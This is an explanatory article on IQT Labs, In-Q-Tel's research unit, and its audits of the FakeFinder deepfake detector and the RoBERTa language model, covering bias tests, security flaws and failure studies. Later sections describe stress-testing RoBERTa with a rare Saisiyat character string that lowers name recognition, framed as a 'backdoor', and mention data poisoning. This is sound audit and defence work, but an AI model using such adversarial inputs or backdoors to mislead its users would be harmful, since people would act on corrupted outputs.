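# IQT Labs: In-Q-Tel's AI audits and AI assurance research

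## What IQT Labs is and how it came to audit AI (1999–2021)

IQT Labs is the applied research arm of In-Q-Tel (IQT), a not-for-profit investment firm that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up in 1999 to bring commercial technology into intelligence and defence work. Between mid-2021 and January 2023, its staff audited three AI systems: FakeFinder, a deepfake detector; RoBERTa, an open-source language model; and SkyScan, which collects images of aircraft and labels them automatically. They published a detailed report on each. Intelligence agencies seldom publish how they check the software they rely on, so the reports show outsiders how people close to those agencies look for faults in AI.

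### In-Q-Tel and its ties to the CIA

In the late 1990s much of the newest technology was coming out of Silicon Valley, and the CIA had trouble getting hold of it. German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, describes the agency's response largely through Sue Gordon, the career CIA officer who drove it. In her account, the national-security market suited the big defence contractors, but start-ups could not get into it. The CIA therefore set up In-Q-Tel, an investor outside government that could deal with small companies quickly. The Q refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films. Its early investments included the data-analysis company Palantir and a mapping company, Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth.

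In-Q-Tel makes two kinds of deal, according to IQT's *our history*. Under a technology development agreement, it typically invests $500,000 to $3 million, and the company adapts its product to a government need. An equity-only investment is smaller, usually $250,000 to $500,000, and gives In-Q-Tel an early look at a technology that an agency may want later. In both cases, In-Q-Tel's technical staff vet the company first, and In-Q-Tel takes a small stake and sends an observer to the company's board. German reports that In-Q-Tel then counts "pilots and adoptions", meaning the products that people in government test and those they go on using.

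In-Q-Tel is legally a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, not a government agency or part of the CIA. A not-for-profit corporation has no shareholders, so the CIA influences it through contracts and funding. According to its tax filing for the year to March 2025, reproduced in Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*, In-Q-Tel is bound by a charter agreement and annual contracts with the CIA. It has gained other customers since 1999. IQT lists the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security among its partners, along with several military commands and the intelligence communities of Britain and Australia.

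The same filing lists revenue of $132.1 million and expenses of $134.1 million for the year. Contributions and grants made up $114.2 million of the revenue, and investment income made up most of the rest. Assets were $980.6 million, with just over half in investments that serve the firm's mission and another $362.1 million in publicly traded securities. Revenue varies widely from year to year. ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* lists $324.4 million for the year to March 2021 and $108.3 million for the year to March 2024. The public money, which comes in as contributions, fell much less, from $115.9 million to $103.3 million. Nearly all of the drop in revenue came from the "program services" line, which was negative in the later year.

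A board of trustees governs the firm. The 2025 filing lists eleven voting members, nine of them independent. The chairman, Michael Crow, is president of Arizona State University and helped Gordon found In-Q-Tel. IQT's *our team* also lists George Tenet, who headed the CIA when it created In-Q-Tel, Stephanie O'Sullivan, who once ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, and Stephen Preston, a former general counsel of both the CIA and the Defense Department. Venture capitalists hold several of the other seats. German notes that some news outlets have criticised the board because, in a few cases, members had ties to companies that In-Q-Tel backed. In-Q-Tel, which includes IQT Labs, is thus legally independent of the CIA but has close personnel ties to it.

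### The Labs and the units around them

The Labs do a different job from the investors. IQT Labs' *Technology Ahead of the Startup* describes them as a group of technologists, engineers and data scientists who pick the parts of a national-security problem that they can tackle quickly and in the open. They release code, datasets and papers. "Ahead of the startup" means that they explore a technology before there is a company to invest in.

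*A Practitioner's Perspective* (Chadda, 2023) lists "unclassified proxy problems" among the features of the Labs. These are public stand-ins for classified problems, and they allow the work to be done in the open. For instance, if an agency wanted software that recognises certain objects in secret imagery, a research team could build and test something similar on publicly available pictures. The team could then publish everything, as the Labs can with its audits, but in both cases the results apply to an agency's real problem only as far as the stand-in resembles it, which outsiders can't judge.

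IQT Labs' projects have dealt with subjects including threats to the software supply chain, a "teachable camera" that detects objects of interest in the field, automatic matching of fact-checked claims about COVID-19, and ways to choose the best mix of training data for a model. Most of this work is prototyping. The aim is to learn what a technology can do and where it fails, and rarely to build a finished product.

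In-Q-Tel had several small research units of this kind. Lab41 built open-source machine-learning tools for intelligence analysts. CosmiQ Works applied machine learning to satellite imagery and other remote-sensing data. Kratos' *constellations podcast episode 69* introduces Ryan Lewis as the unit's co-founder and head. CosmiQ Works also co-founded and managed SpaceNet, a non-profit that promotes open-source research on machine learning for geospatial data. Another unit, B.Next, worked on biosecurity.

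These units merged gradually. ProPublica lists the job titles of In-Q-Tel's officers and best-paid staff for each year, which allows a rough reconstruction. The filing for the year to March 2017 already names a director of IQT Labs and a separate director of a unit called Cyber Reboot. A year later the Cyber Reboot title was gone and its holder was running technology programmes. By the year to March 2021, one executive vice president ran both the Labs and In-Q-Tel's international business. The Labs' own project list includes SpaceNet, the CosmiQ Works project, which suggests that the satellite work ended up there.

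B.Next, the biosecurity unit, still had its own director in the filing for the year to March 2021. IQT's press release announcing IQT Emerge, a programme to help government partners commercialise their ideas, also named IQT Labs and B.Next as separate parts of the organisation. B.Next therefore seems to have stayed outside the Labs, at least formally, until about the time the AI audits began. However, IQT Labs' promotional video *Research for the Common Good* mentions biotechnology among the Labs' own skills, alongside machine learning, geospatial analysis, cybersecurity and design.

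### The people, and what has become of the name

Andrea Brennen has been the person most consistently involved in the assurance work. She was In-Q-Tel's vice president for design and data visualisation in 2021 and senior vice president and deputy director by 2023, and in 2026 she is senior vice president for applied research. Ryan Ashley, a senior software engineer, wrote the first public account of the audits with her. Arihant Chadda was a data scientist at the Labs. Ricardo Calix, JJ Ben-Joseph, Mona Gogia and George Sieniawski also did assurance work there.

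A designer is a slightly unusual public face for a technical audit programme, but having one fits the view of auditing that the Labs came to hold. Brennen writes in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that many data scientists have "a positive bias towards AI and ML models", and that a team of people who think alike may put consensus ahead of honest criticism. The Labs therefore brought designers, lawyers and hardware specialists into their audit teams.

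The name "IQT Labs" has since faded. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide deck hosted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives Brennen's affiliation as "Applied Research, IQT" and attributes the earlier work simply to IQT. The last officer whose title in the tax filings mentions the Labs left that post in April 2022. But In-Q-Tel's stated mission still includes "exploration and applied research" in the filing it signed in February 2026.

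Its prospects are less clear. In May 2026 In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told Axios that the firm would make a smaller number of big bets in areas such as autonomy, logistics under attack and critical infrastructure (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026). About a dozen of its roughly 180 staff left or lost their jobs as a result, but Axios does not say which teams they came from. The firm's recap of that spring (IQT, 2026) covers investments, podcasts and press appearances but does not mention the Labs. The omission is weak evidence, since a portfolio newsletter has little reason to mention research. Most likely, a small applied research team carried on into 2026 under a plainer name, inside a firm that has shifted its focus towards getting hardware and software to the front quickly.

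### Why the assurance work began

The Labs started their AI assurance initiative in the spring of 2021, about eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They did so because they had just finished studying how AI tools go wrong in practice and had found that the official guidance on responsible AI gave auditors too little to work with. The Labs also build software themselves, and Brennen and Ashley write in *AI Assurance* that they wanted internal auditing to become a regular part of that work.

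The Labs use three terms in ways that differ a little from common usage:

- **AI assurance** is the attempt to answer a question that Brennen puts in one line: "Is your AI doing what you think it's doing?" The standard is the user's belief about the tool. A detector that finds only one kind of fake is a problem if its users think that it finds all kinds, and much less of one if they know its limits.
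- **An AI audit**, or red-teaming exercise, is a "time-bound evaluation of risks posed by AI systems". In computer security, red-teaming usually means playing the attacker. The Labs' version includes attacks but also takes in bias, confusing displays and careless use.
- **An AI incident** is an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to immediate or potential harm to people or property. It may or may not involve an attacker. Because potential harm is enough, a near miss also counts.

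### The study of 169 failures

In 2021 the Labs worked with BNH.ai, a Washington law firm that specialises in AI liability, to collect and analyse 169 failures of AI tools. The failures happened between 1988 and 2021, and all had been reported in the news. The Labs and BNH.ai sorted them by whether someone had caused them on purpose. Brennen and Ashley report that 95% were unintentional, which leaves eight or nine that involved an attacker.

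The failures in the news cases had more ordinary causes than adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model, though much of the academic research at the time focused on such attacks. Developers had not validated a model properly, or had trained it on data with a bias that nobody noticed. Some models relied on irrelevant features of the data, and people then acted on the predictions. In other cases an organisation had not thought through the consequences for privacy, or a tool did not show how it had reached a decision. Brennen and Ashley single out a pattern that recurred "again and again", in which someone overestimated a tool, did not know or ignored its limits, or used it without considering the consequences.

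*When AI Fails*, a white paper from the same year, also divided failures into unintentional and intentional ones, in two lists that Brennen reproduces. The unintentional failures include discrimination, user error, opaqueness, decisions the system was not authorised to make, and data drift, in which real-world conditions come to differ from the data the model learned from. The intentional failures include data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in the training data), model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times), and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

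The 95% figure is based on failures reported in the news, which Brennen and Ashley acknowledge are only a fraction of those that occur. That fraction is not a random sample. A successful attack may leave no visible trace. The owner of a copied model might never find out, and a company that does has reasons to keep quiet. Failures inside intelligence agencies would mostly be secret. Many small accidents also go unreported, so it is not obvious which way the sample is biased overall. The cases also stop in 2021, before chatbots let anyone with a browser attack a language model.

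Attacks could have been as common as accidents only if an accident was about nineteen times as likely as an attack to make the news. That is a large gap, though a conceivable one for the quieter kinds of attack. The figure therefore gives some reason to think that accidents outnumbered attacks among the AI tools of that period, but no reason to trust the exact proportion. It cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI tools were running without trouble.

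The study is more reliable as a catalogue of failures. One well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure happens, and 169 of them make a useful list of things to look for. The practical lesson for auditors was to spend time on training data, documentation and what users understand, as well as hostile inputs.

### A framework of questions

The most readily available official guidance was the *AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published what Brennen calls a preliminary version in June 2020. It consists of questions for the people who build, buy and manage AI. The questions are meant to help them reach a shared understanding of a system's purpose and use it ethically.

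Four of its sections mattered most to the Labs: purpose, which covers a system's goals and the risks that come with them; human judgment and accountability; undesired bias and objectivity; and testing. Together they address much of what went wrong in the 169 cases.

The framework's questions were hard to turn into tests. Brennen's example is the section on bias, which does not specify how to test a model for bias or when an auditor should treat a bias as a significant risk. An auditor applying that section to a tool that analyses faces would have to decide which groups of people to compare, which kind of error to count, and how large a difference is too large. She would also need enough test images of each group to tell a real difference from chance. Two competent auditors could answer the framework's questions in good faith, make these choices differently, and reach opposite verdicts on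 the same tool.

The framework could not sensibly have fixed one acceptable error rate for a whole community of agencies. Brennen's own account of risk implies this, because she defines risk by how likely an error is and how serious its consequences are, including the effort of recovery. Those consequences depend on the use. A name missed in a document search may be trivial in one office but spoil an intelligence assessment in another. An auditor can fairly ask for a procedure for choosing tests, running them and setting a threshold for the use at hand. The Labs set out to develop one by auditing real tools and publishing what they did.

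The first audit, of FakeFinder, ran from July to September 2021. Brennen and Ashley judged three months too short to answer every question in the framework rigorously, so they kept to the four sections and examined the tool from four perspectives: ethics, bias, cybersecurity and user experience. They consulted software engineers, data scientists, designers, lawyers, and specialists in disinformation, AI policy and media ethics.

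## The audit of the deepfake detector FakeFinder (2021)

FakeFinder estimates whether a video is a deepfake, meaning one altered or generated with deep learning, usually to show a person doing or saying something they never did or said. IQT Labs staff built the tool earlier in 2021, but its six detection models came from elsewhere. Five had taken the top five places in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition that closed in March 2020. The sixth, Boken, had won the DeeperForensics Challenge. IQT Labs put all six behind one interface. A user uploads a video, and each model returns a score for its confidence that the video is fake. In the visual version that IQT described at release, the user sees each model's score and a combined score on a colour scale from blue to red.

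Even the winning models had performed poorly on unfamiliar videos. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best of 35,109 submissions classified 82.56% of the public test videos correctly. Selim Seferbekov's winning model was right on 65.18% of 10,000 videos that entrants had never seen. Half of those videos were fake, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

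Brennen and Ashley ran the audit, and the law firm BNH.ai carried out the bias tests.

### The ethical matrix

To weigh the tool's possible errors, Brennen and Ashley first imagined one use of it, in which an intelligence analyst sifts through found videos and a manipulated one would deserve a closer look. They then filled in an ethical matrix, an exercise from a book chapter by Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn that is meant for people with no training in ethics. The matrix has a row for each group that the tool might affect and columns for autonomy, well-being and justice. Participants must fill in every cell, which makes them think about groups and harms that they might otherwise skip.

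The first version had six rows: the FakeFinder team, the people who built the detection models, the analysts who would use the tool, the people filmed for the training videos, the people in uploaded videos, and Facebook, which owned the training data. Brennen and Ashley interviewed the FakeFinder developers about their goals and the risks they had considered. They marked cells yellow if an issue needed more thought and red if it was a main concern.

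They then showed the table to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of whom had any connection to FakeFinder, and asked what was missing. The second version focused on the tool's two possible errors, false positives (genuine videos it calls fake) and false negatives (fakes it misses). It also added two groups, media consumers and video producers, that an error can harm even if they never use the tool. A producer whose genuine footage is flagged may lose credibility, and a viewer may believe a fake that an analyst has cleared.

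Brennen and Ashley saw speed as the main benefit, because analysts cannot check every available video by hand. They did not argue that the tool judges a single video better than a person does. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) compared six publicly accessible detection tools with professional investigators, and the investigators did better than all six.

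Two main risks remained after the exercise. Users could not tell what criteria FakeFinder applied, and it might treat some groups of people worse than others. Brennen and Ashley advised any organisation adopting the tool to write a policy on how staff may use its results. The policy should state that nobody can fully say which manipulations FakeFinder catches, that people also make deepfakes for harmless reasons, and that the scores are probabilities. It should also set a minimum score for acting on a result.

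### A detector of face swaps

The audit's best-known finding came from looking at the tool as a first-time user would. Brennen and Ashley concluded that every fake in the challenge's training data was a face swap, which puts one person's face onto another person's body and movements. Other kinds of deepfake include altering a speaker's lips to match new words and cloning a voice. They found nothing in FakeFinder's interface or documentation to tell users that the training data contained only face swaps. An analyst who got a low score for a lip-synced speech could therefore take it as evidence that the speech was real, although the models had not been trained on that kind of fake.

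*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) confirms their conclusion about the training data. It describes 119,154 training clips, of which 100,000 were fakes. Facebook made the fakes with four methods, all of which gave the person in a video somebody else's face. It also replaced the voice in some of the dataset's clips, both real and fake, but did not count a false voice as a deepfake. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias note in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II* that all the winning models used only the video frames, so they could not have detected a false voice anyway. They also describe the Labs' own entry, which did analyse sound.

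The paper by Dolhansky and colleagues contradicts part of the audit's account of the test data. Brennen and Ashley believed that the fakes in the test set included "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing such as changing the frame rate, and suspected that Facebook wanted to see whether the models would catch these too. According to Dolhansky and colleagues, Facebook made half of the test videos itself and applied random distortions, including frame-rate changes, to about 70% of them, both real and fake. A distorted real clip still counted as real, so a model that treated an odd frame rate as a sign of fakery would have scored worse. This half of the test therefore measured how well models spot face swaps in degraded video. The other half came from the internet, and Dolhansky and colleagues do not say which techniques people used to make the fakes in it.

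The five winners did far worse on the internet half. The competition scored models by log loss, which penalizes wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are. Lower is better, and a model that answers "50%" every time scores about 0.69. The winners scored between 0.17 and 0.22 on Facebook's own clips. On the internet videos they scored between 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as answering "50%" every time, though the best of them still gave a fake a higher score than a genuine video about 73% of the time.

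This drop could be due to unfamiliar kinds of fake or to unfamiliar cameras, lighting or compression. Brennen and Ashley therefore had good reason, in their post on the 2021 audit, to leave open which other fakes the models catch. Two years later, Brennen wrote that many models trained on the dataset "failed to find other kinds of deepfakes", but she did not cite a test. She may well be right, though the competition results do not establish it. Good scores on the old test sets are also weak evidence that a model can detect current fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the older academic benchmarks as out of date and unlike the deepfakes that circulate in practice.

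Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) mentioned "face swaps and voice alterations" on the day the competition opened, so Brennen and Ashley also overstated the case when they wrote that Facebook had not told competitors that the fakes were face swaps. Facebook held back the details of the methods until the end, according to *DeepFake Detection Challenge*, a post by Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz, two data scientists at IQT Labs. They already explained there that the videos labelled as deepfakes were face swaps. IQT likewise introduced FakeFinder as a way to find videos of people talking that had been "manipulated to feature a different person's face". So some people at the Labs knew about the limit, but the interface did not show it to analysts. Adding a sentence there would have helped a lot, and Brennen and Ashley recommended making the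 detection criteria clearer in the interface.

### How the lawyers tested for bias

Brennen and Ashley had reason to expect bias, because Facebook's researchers had reported in April 2021 that the five winning models did worse on people with darker skin. The Labs asked BNH.ai for a legally defensible way to test for it, and the firm tested two of the six models, Selimsef (Seferbekov's first-place entry) and NTech (the third-place entry, from the team NTechLab).

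The auditors used part of a preview dataset that Facebook had released before the competition. The dataset had no demographic labels, so people involved in the audit labelled each person in the videos as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as female or male. A face swap combines one person's face with another's body, and Brennen and Ashley found no precedent for choosing which person's labels to use. The auditors therefore tested Selimsef four times, by face and by body, on both the training and the test portions of the preview. Faces and bodies gave similar results, so they tested NTech on faces alone.

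The main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which Hall and Burt (2022), in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, a slide deck by the two BNH.ai founders, define in terms of outcomes. For a detector, it comes to this:

adverse impact ratio = (share of the protected group's videos flagged as fake) ÷ (share of the control group's videos flagged as fake)

White people and men served as the control groups. If a model flags 100 of 200 videos of White people (50%) and 18 of 50 videos of South Asian people (36%), the ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this model would fail. Hall and Burt also set an upper limit of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), which applies the same test when the control group is flagged less often. The Labs borrowed the rule because nobody had set a standard for deepfake detectors.

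The ratio does not depend on whether the flags are correct. If exactly 18 of the 50 South Asian videos in the example were fake and the model flagged only those, it would still score 0.72 despite making no mistakes. So the auditors also tested for differential validity, which means comparing the groups on accuracy and on each type of error. Finally, they ran t-tests on the scores the models gave to correctly detected fakes. A t-test estimates how easily chance alone could produce a difference between two averages, and the auditors used the usual 5% cut-off. The result also depends on the number of videos, so a tiny difference can pass the test in a large sample and a large difference can fail it in a small one.

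### What the bias tests found

Both models failed the four-fifths rule for South Asian faces and passed it for the other groups. Both also had error rates outside the acceptable band. Brennen and Ashley report that Selimsef was more likely to be wrong about the protected racial groups than about White people, and about men than about women. Its accuracy fell sharply on the test portion, which they read as possible overfitting, meaning the model had learned its training examples too closely. Another possible reason is that Facebook had lowered the frame rate, resolution or encoding quality of two-thirds of the test clips but left the training clips unchanged.

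Hall and Burt published a full set of ratios for one model. They do not name the model, but the ratios match those that Brennen and Ashley give for NTech on the training portion. A ratio of 1 means the two groups fared equally.

| Comparison | Adverse impact ratio | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 1.005 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
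| Black to White | 0.821 | 0.969 | 0 | 3.488 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 1.017 | 0 | 0 |
| Female to male | 1.035 | 0.988 | undefined (no errors on men) | 2.276 |

The top row contains the figure that people quote from the audit, which is that NTech wrongly called genuine videos fake 6.44 times as often for East Asian faces as for White ones. The Labs' post does not give the rates behind this ratio, but they can be calculated from the ratios it lists, because the shares of fakes that a model catches and misses add up to 1 in every group. Let T be the share of fakes that NTech caught among White faces. For East Asian faces, Hall and Burt list 1.012 times the share caught and 0.394 times the share missed, so 1.012T + 0.394(1 − T) = 1, and T is about 0.98. The same calculation for genuine videos gives a false positive rate of about 0.5% for White faces and 3.2% for East Asian faces.

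An analyst would notice the difference between these rates, even though both look small. If she ran 10,000 videos of each group through the model, with ten fakes in each batch, she would get about 50 false alarms for the White group and about 320 for the East Asian group. In both batches, most flagged videos would be genuine.

The evidence for the ratio is thin, however. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the whole preview dataset shows only 66 people, roughly 9% of them East Asian, or about six people. Only about 1,140 of its 5,214 videos were genuine. If these were spread evenly across the 66 people, the two rates correspond to about three false alarms on East Asian faces and four on White ones. The auditors labelled only a subset, so the real counts may have been even lower. One or two more or fewer false alarms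 would change the ratio a great deal.

The result for Black faces gets less attention but probably has more evidence behind it. NTech missed about 6.7% of the fakes with Black faces, against 1.9% for White faces. Fakes made up nearly four-fifths of the preview, so the same estimate gives dozens of misses in each group, although the misses on Black faces come from only about 13 actors. On the test portion, the model's scores for correctly detected fakes also differed by 10.67% between White and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. Brennen and Ashley considered both gaps a problem.

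The model failed the four-fifths test for South Asian faces, but both error ratios in that row are zero, so it classified every South Asian video correctly. The low adverse impact ratio can therefore only mean that fakes made up a smaller share of the South Asian videos than of the White ones. Brennen and Ashley suspected that there were too few examples, and the preview contained only about two South Asian people.

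Facebook's own test was much larger. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) matched 4,945 of the challenge's test videos with the actors' self-reported age and gender and with skin tones judged by eight raters. All five winning models did worse on darker skin. NTech's performed most evenly across age, gender and lighting, but about 44% of the genuine videos it wrongly called fake showed people with the two darkest of six skin types, who made up roughly a third of the dataset. In the Labs' sample, the same model made no such error on a Black face. The larger study supports the general worry about bias and also shows how misleading a small sample can be. It did not analyze East Asian faces separately.

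Brennen and Ashley acknowledged several of these limits. Their labels recorded how the people in the videos looked to the labellers, who were not a very diverse team, and those people might have described themselves differently. They recommended testing the other four models. They also noted that combining six models might reduce the bias of any one of them, though nobody had checked this.

US racial categories suit American courts better than intelligence work. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025; the journal misspells Brennen's name) points out that these categories may hide important differences within foreign populations, which intelligence analysts mostly study. The paper also treats the bias as a performance problem, because a detector that does much worse on some faces is unreliable for assessing videos of those people, even if no law against discrimination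 applies. This approach seems more useful for an intelligence agency, and it would require error rates for the populations the agency watches.

### Security flaws in a prototype

The most serious security problems were unrelated to deepfakes. Ashley, reviewing FakeFinder's code by hand, found that the part that receives uploads did not check a file's type or clean up the name the user gave it. An attacker without an account could exploit this to take over the system, read other people's videos and steal the credentials for its cloud services. The developers had also left on debugging settings meant for use while writing software. These made the upload flaw worse and opened another way into the system, which the auditors used to reach the detection models and their weights.

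FakeFinder's size added to the risk, because it needed at least eight cloud servers, shared storage and a registry of software images, and a user could easily set one of them up wrongly. Brennen and Ashley warned in particular about users who would give the system their own access rights because they could not create more limited ones. The auditors also checked FakeFinder's software libraries against public lists of known flaws. They considered fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, but found few ready-made tools for video and had no time to build one.

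Brennen and Ashley recommended ordinary good practice: automate the set-up, turn debugging off, make file systems read-only where possible, encrypt traffic between the components, rewrite the faulty upload functions and warn affected users. They described FakeFinder as a prototype, and data science prototypes do not usually get careful security work. They were concerned that somebody would mistake it for a finished product.

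### Auditing one's own tool

The Labs were examining their colleagues' work, which is a reason to doubt the audit. Hall and Burt define an audit as an official exercise by independent parties, and warn that without clear standards audits often turn into marketing. They acknowledge that people also use the word for internal reviews, which describes this one better. The Labs chose FakeFinder because they wanted to make internal audits routine and because deepfake detection was a new and timely use of AI. Auditing a tool from their own organisation also gave them easy access to its developers.

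There is little sign that the auditors were lenient with the tool. They published a flaw in their colleagues' code that allowed a full takeover, and they brought in outsiders for the bias tests and the ethical review. It was probably easier to be critical because the bias and the gap in the training data came from models and data that other people had made. Independence would have mattered more after the audit, since nobody outside In-Q-Tel could insist on repairs.

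In early 2022 Brennen and Ashley wrote that they were working with the FakeFinder team to fix the upload flaw. They did not report finishing the fix in their later posts on the audit, nor did Brennen in her 2023 account of the lessons. The Labs have not published bias tests of the remaining four models.

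## The audit of the language model RoBERTa and the attempt to make its test repeatable (2022–2024)

For their second audit, in 2022, the Labs chose RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019 as an improvement on Google's BERT. It is not a chatbot. Facebook pre-trained it to predict words blanked out of a huge amount of text. Other developers then fine-tune it for one task by training it a little further on examples. The Labs looked at four versions: two trained on English and two, called XLM-RoBERTa, trained on about 100 languages. The largest has roughly 550 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is small and old by 2026 standards.

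RoBERTa was still very popular at the time. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, count about 27.2 million downloads of its four versions in one month of 2023. A developer can run such a model with a few lines of code without learning much about how it works, so one weakness can end up in many products.

### A model without a use

The Labs had added two data scientists, a software engineer and a data visualisation expert to the audit team. FakeFinder had an interface and a clear purpose, but RoBERTa is only a component that programmers build into other software, so the team had to decide what somebody might use it for before they could ask whether it was biased or harmful. According to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*, a post based on interviews with the auditors, they imagined a user, such as an analyst, who has a pile of documents and wants a list of everyone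 named in them. This task is a form of named entity recognition (NER), which means finding the names of people, places, organisations and other things in text.

The auditors based a bias test on the invented use, because a tool that finds common English names but misses Russian or Arabic ones would leave people off the analyst's list. The ethical review was harder. Brennen compared it to evaluating "the ethical implications of a hammer", even though the auditors had used reported cases involving language models to fill in an ethical matrix like the one for FakeFinder. They found these cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures.

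### Foreign names in English novels

The Labs' data scientists started with 13 novels in English, among them *The Great Gatsby* and *Dracula*, in which someone had already labelled every mention of a character. As Calix and Ben-Joseph explain in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, they replaced the characters' names at random with names from another language and ran a version of XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned for NER. In the Russian run, Anne of Green Gables could become Ольга. The labels showed where every name stood, so the auditors could work out recall, the share of the names that the model found. They then compared each language with English:

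recall ratio = (recall with names from the language tested) ÷ (recall with English names)

Calix and Ben-Joseph counted a difference as bias only if it broke the four-fifths rule from the FakeFinder audit, so a language failed if its ratio fell below 0.8. They wanted a strict criterion because some researchers had reported bias based on differences within a model's margin of error.

The team expected the model to fail and was frustrated when it did not. Recall did not fall below the threshold for any of the widely spoken languages, or for Finnish, Icelandic or Amis, a language of Taiwan's east coast. The auditors tried rarer languages until recall dropped below the threshold for Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in northern Taiwan.

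A model can pass the four-fifths rule despite a large difference between groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model finds 95% of English names and 77% of Korean ones. The ratio is 0.81, which passes, yet the model misses 5 in every hundred English names and 23 in every hundred Korean ones, a difference that would certainly matter to an analyst. Comparing the shares of missed names instead can exaggerate a small difference. If the model found 98% of one group's names and 97% of another's, the ratio of missed names would be 1.5, though few users would notice the gap. The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for the margin of error. "No bias" in the Labs' account therefore means that no difference was large enough to break this rule.

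The experiment also changed only the names and left the rest of each novel in English. That makes it a reasonable test for foreign names in English-language reports, but an agency that wants to process documents in Russian or Arabic would need a different test.

### Why Saisiyat names were hard to find

Calix and Ben-Joseph looked for the cause in how text is split up before XLM-RoBERTa processes it. Software divides words into subwords, pieces from a fixed list of about 250,000, and the model learns from the contexts in which each piece appears. The ending "son" appears in Anderson, Peterson and many other names, so it is good evidence that a word is a name. A piece that was rare or missing in the training text gives the model little evidence, and Saisiyat names contained some very unusual combinations of characters.

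To test this, the auditors added one such combination to the end of names from other languages, and recall fell for every language. When they added "son" instead, turning Sofía into Sofíason, recall rose. The team had tried language after language until the model failed on one, and with enough attempts a failure might occur by chance. But chance would not explain why a piece of Saisiyat spelling also lowered recall for names from other languages.

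The experiment does not quite prove the subword account, however, because the string consists entirely of punctuation (a colon, a vertical bar and an apostrophe). The model may perform poorly on any name that ends in stray punctuation, rare or not. A control with other punctuation, or with rare combinations of ordinary letters, could have separated the two explanations, but Calix and Ben-Joseph do not describe one.

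Independent research supports the broader idea that these models depend on familiar names. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) trained XLM-RoBERTa and a multilingual version of BERT on the better-resourced language in each of 13 pairs, then tested them on the other. The models' performance depended largely on how many names the two languages shared. A model that worked mainly from grammar and context should have needed that overlap less. The study dealt with whole names, so it does not settle the question about subwords.

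Calix and Ben-Joseph suggest adding "son" to names to reduce bias. This would not help the analyst, because she would first have to know which words are names, and then she would not need the model. It could work where the names are already known, as in their example of a college ranking applicants.

They also tried the Saisiyat string on a different task, in which they gave the RoBERTa Base model a sentence about a named person "carefully holding" something and had it fill in the object. A separate model scored the completed sentence from −1, the most negative, to 1. With ordinary names, scores were negative for only a few languages, such as Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic. When the string was added to the names, scores became negative for almost every language except Indonesian. IQT's December 2022 announcement of the audit report lists this among the main concerns, as RoBERTa's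 "proclivity to assign negative sentiment to rare names".

The test does not fully support that wording, because the sentences given to the scoring model also included the names. Calix and Ben-Joseph point out that a sentence about Satan holding a baby scores as very negative, while the same sentence about Nina does not. Some or all of the effect may come from the scoring model and not from the objects RoBERTa predicted. Replacing every name with the same neutral word before scoring would have shown how much of the effect came from the scoring model. The auditors' worry that a rare name could put a job application at the bottom of a ranking is plausible, but they did not test a system that ranks applicants.

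### A backdoor that nobody planted

The Labs call the Saisiyat string a "backdoor", and Calix describes its use as "a kind of poisoning". These words usually describe an attack in which someone poisons the training data so that the model later misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs*, by Beniwal, Panda and colleagues, uses them this way. Nobody did this to RoBERTa. The auditors found a gap in what the model had learned, which anyone can exploit by changing the input text. Security researchers would normally call that evasion, or an adversarial input.

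The choice of word affects what a user should do about the gap. Knowing who trained a model, and on what data, helps protect against a planted backdoor. RoBERTa came from a well-known company, so checking its origin would have revealed nothing. Testing the model on odd inputs would help, as would removing stray characters from documents before processing them. The gap is worse than a planted backdoor in one respect, because an attacker needs no access to the training, but a person reading the text would see at once that something was wrong with the name.

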